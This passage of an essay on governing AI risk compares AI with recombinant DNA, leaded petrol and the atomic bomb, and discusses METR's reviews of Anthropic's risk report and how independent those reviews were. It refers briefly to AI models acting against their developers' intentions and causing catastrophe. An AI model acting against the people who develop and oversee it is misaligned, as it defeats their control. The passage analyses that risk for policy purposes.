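Recombinant DNA and nanotechnology probably turned out well more because their hazards were small than because their rules were good. AI looks similar at the moment, but its case is much less reassuring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

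The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was weak in 1975 and remained so, which kept the evidence of its safety useful. AI companies, by contrast, are spending enormous sums to remove the limits that made their models safe in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for models that speed up AI research.

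The two reviews are better than anything outsiders had on leaded petrol in the 1930s, when the industry did nearly all the research. But they depended on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, though it did neither. The reviewers saw only its internal report. METR had much more access for the November review, but Anthropic could still remove private information. Neither arrangement gives METR the independence NASA had when it measured the ozone hole. The Commission's new powers could provide more independence, and so could Amodei's proposal that every leading company admit evaluators and give them roughly the same access as employees.

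The Knight Institute's essay gives a more hopeful reason to expect low risk. It argues that harm comes mainly from using AI rather than developing it, and that hospitals and other places where mistakes can do serious harm adopt it slowly. Governments would then have time to write rules as each use appeared. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced automatic trading halts. The argument fits Parson's point that acting late often works. It is strong for medical or financial software but weaker for a model that its developer already uses to write code and run experiments, because that model could cause harm before the developer sells it to anyone.

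### Will leaders act without a disaster?

Many people who work on AI risk expect governments to do little until AI kills a large number of people. In 2026 some of them argued that this expectation relies on the wrong comparisons. They said politicians could wait for proof that pesticides or oil spills were harmful because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a single AI disaster could kill everyone, including politicians, and could happen without a smaller one coming first. On this view, leaders who understood the danger would treat AI as they treat the threat of war. The main obstacle, they argued, is that leaders do not yet understand it, and public statements, patient explanation and incidents that kill no one can all help.

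Critics reply that understanding a danger in the abstract rarely moves people, because most form such beliefs emotionally and a forecast affects them less than something they have seen. Some of these critics still think a real disaster is unnecessary, because a detailed story or film about one might be vivid enough.

The events of 2026 partly support the optimists. The administration changed its position in June, before any AI disaster and apparently before that summer's most publicised break-ins, and most of the public already wants development to slow. But the measures leaders have adopted since then are mostly voluntary. The 2008 financial crisis also counts against the idea that personal danger is enough to make powerful people heed a warning.

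The optimists' best precedent is the atomic bomb, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one. Klyman and Piliero note that efforts to govern nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Before that, the American government had responded to the danger by building the bomb, because it feared Germany would build one first. A president who thinks a rival's AI is the greatest threat to his country can likewise take the risk seriously and decide to speed up AI development.
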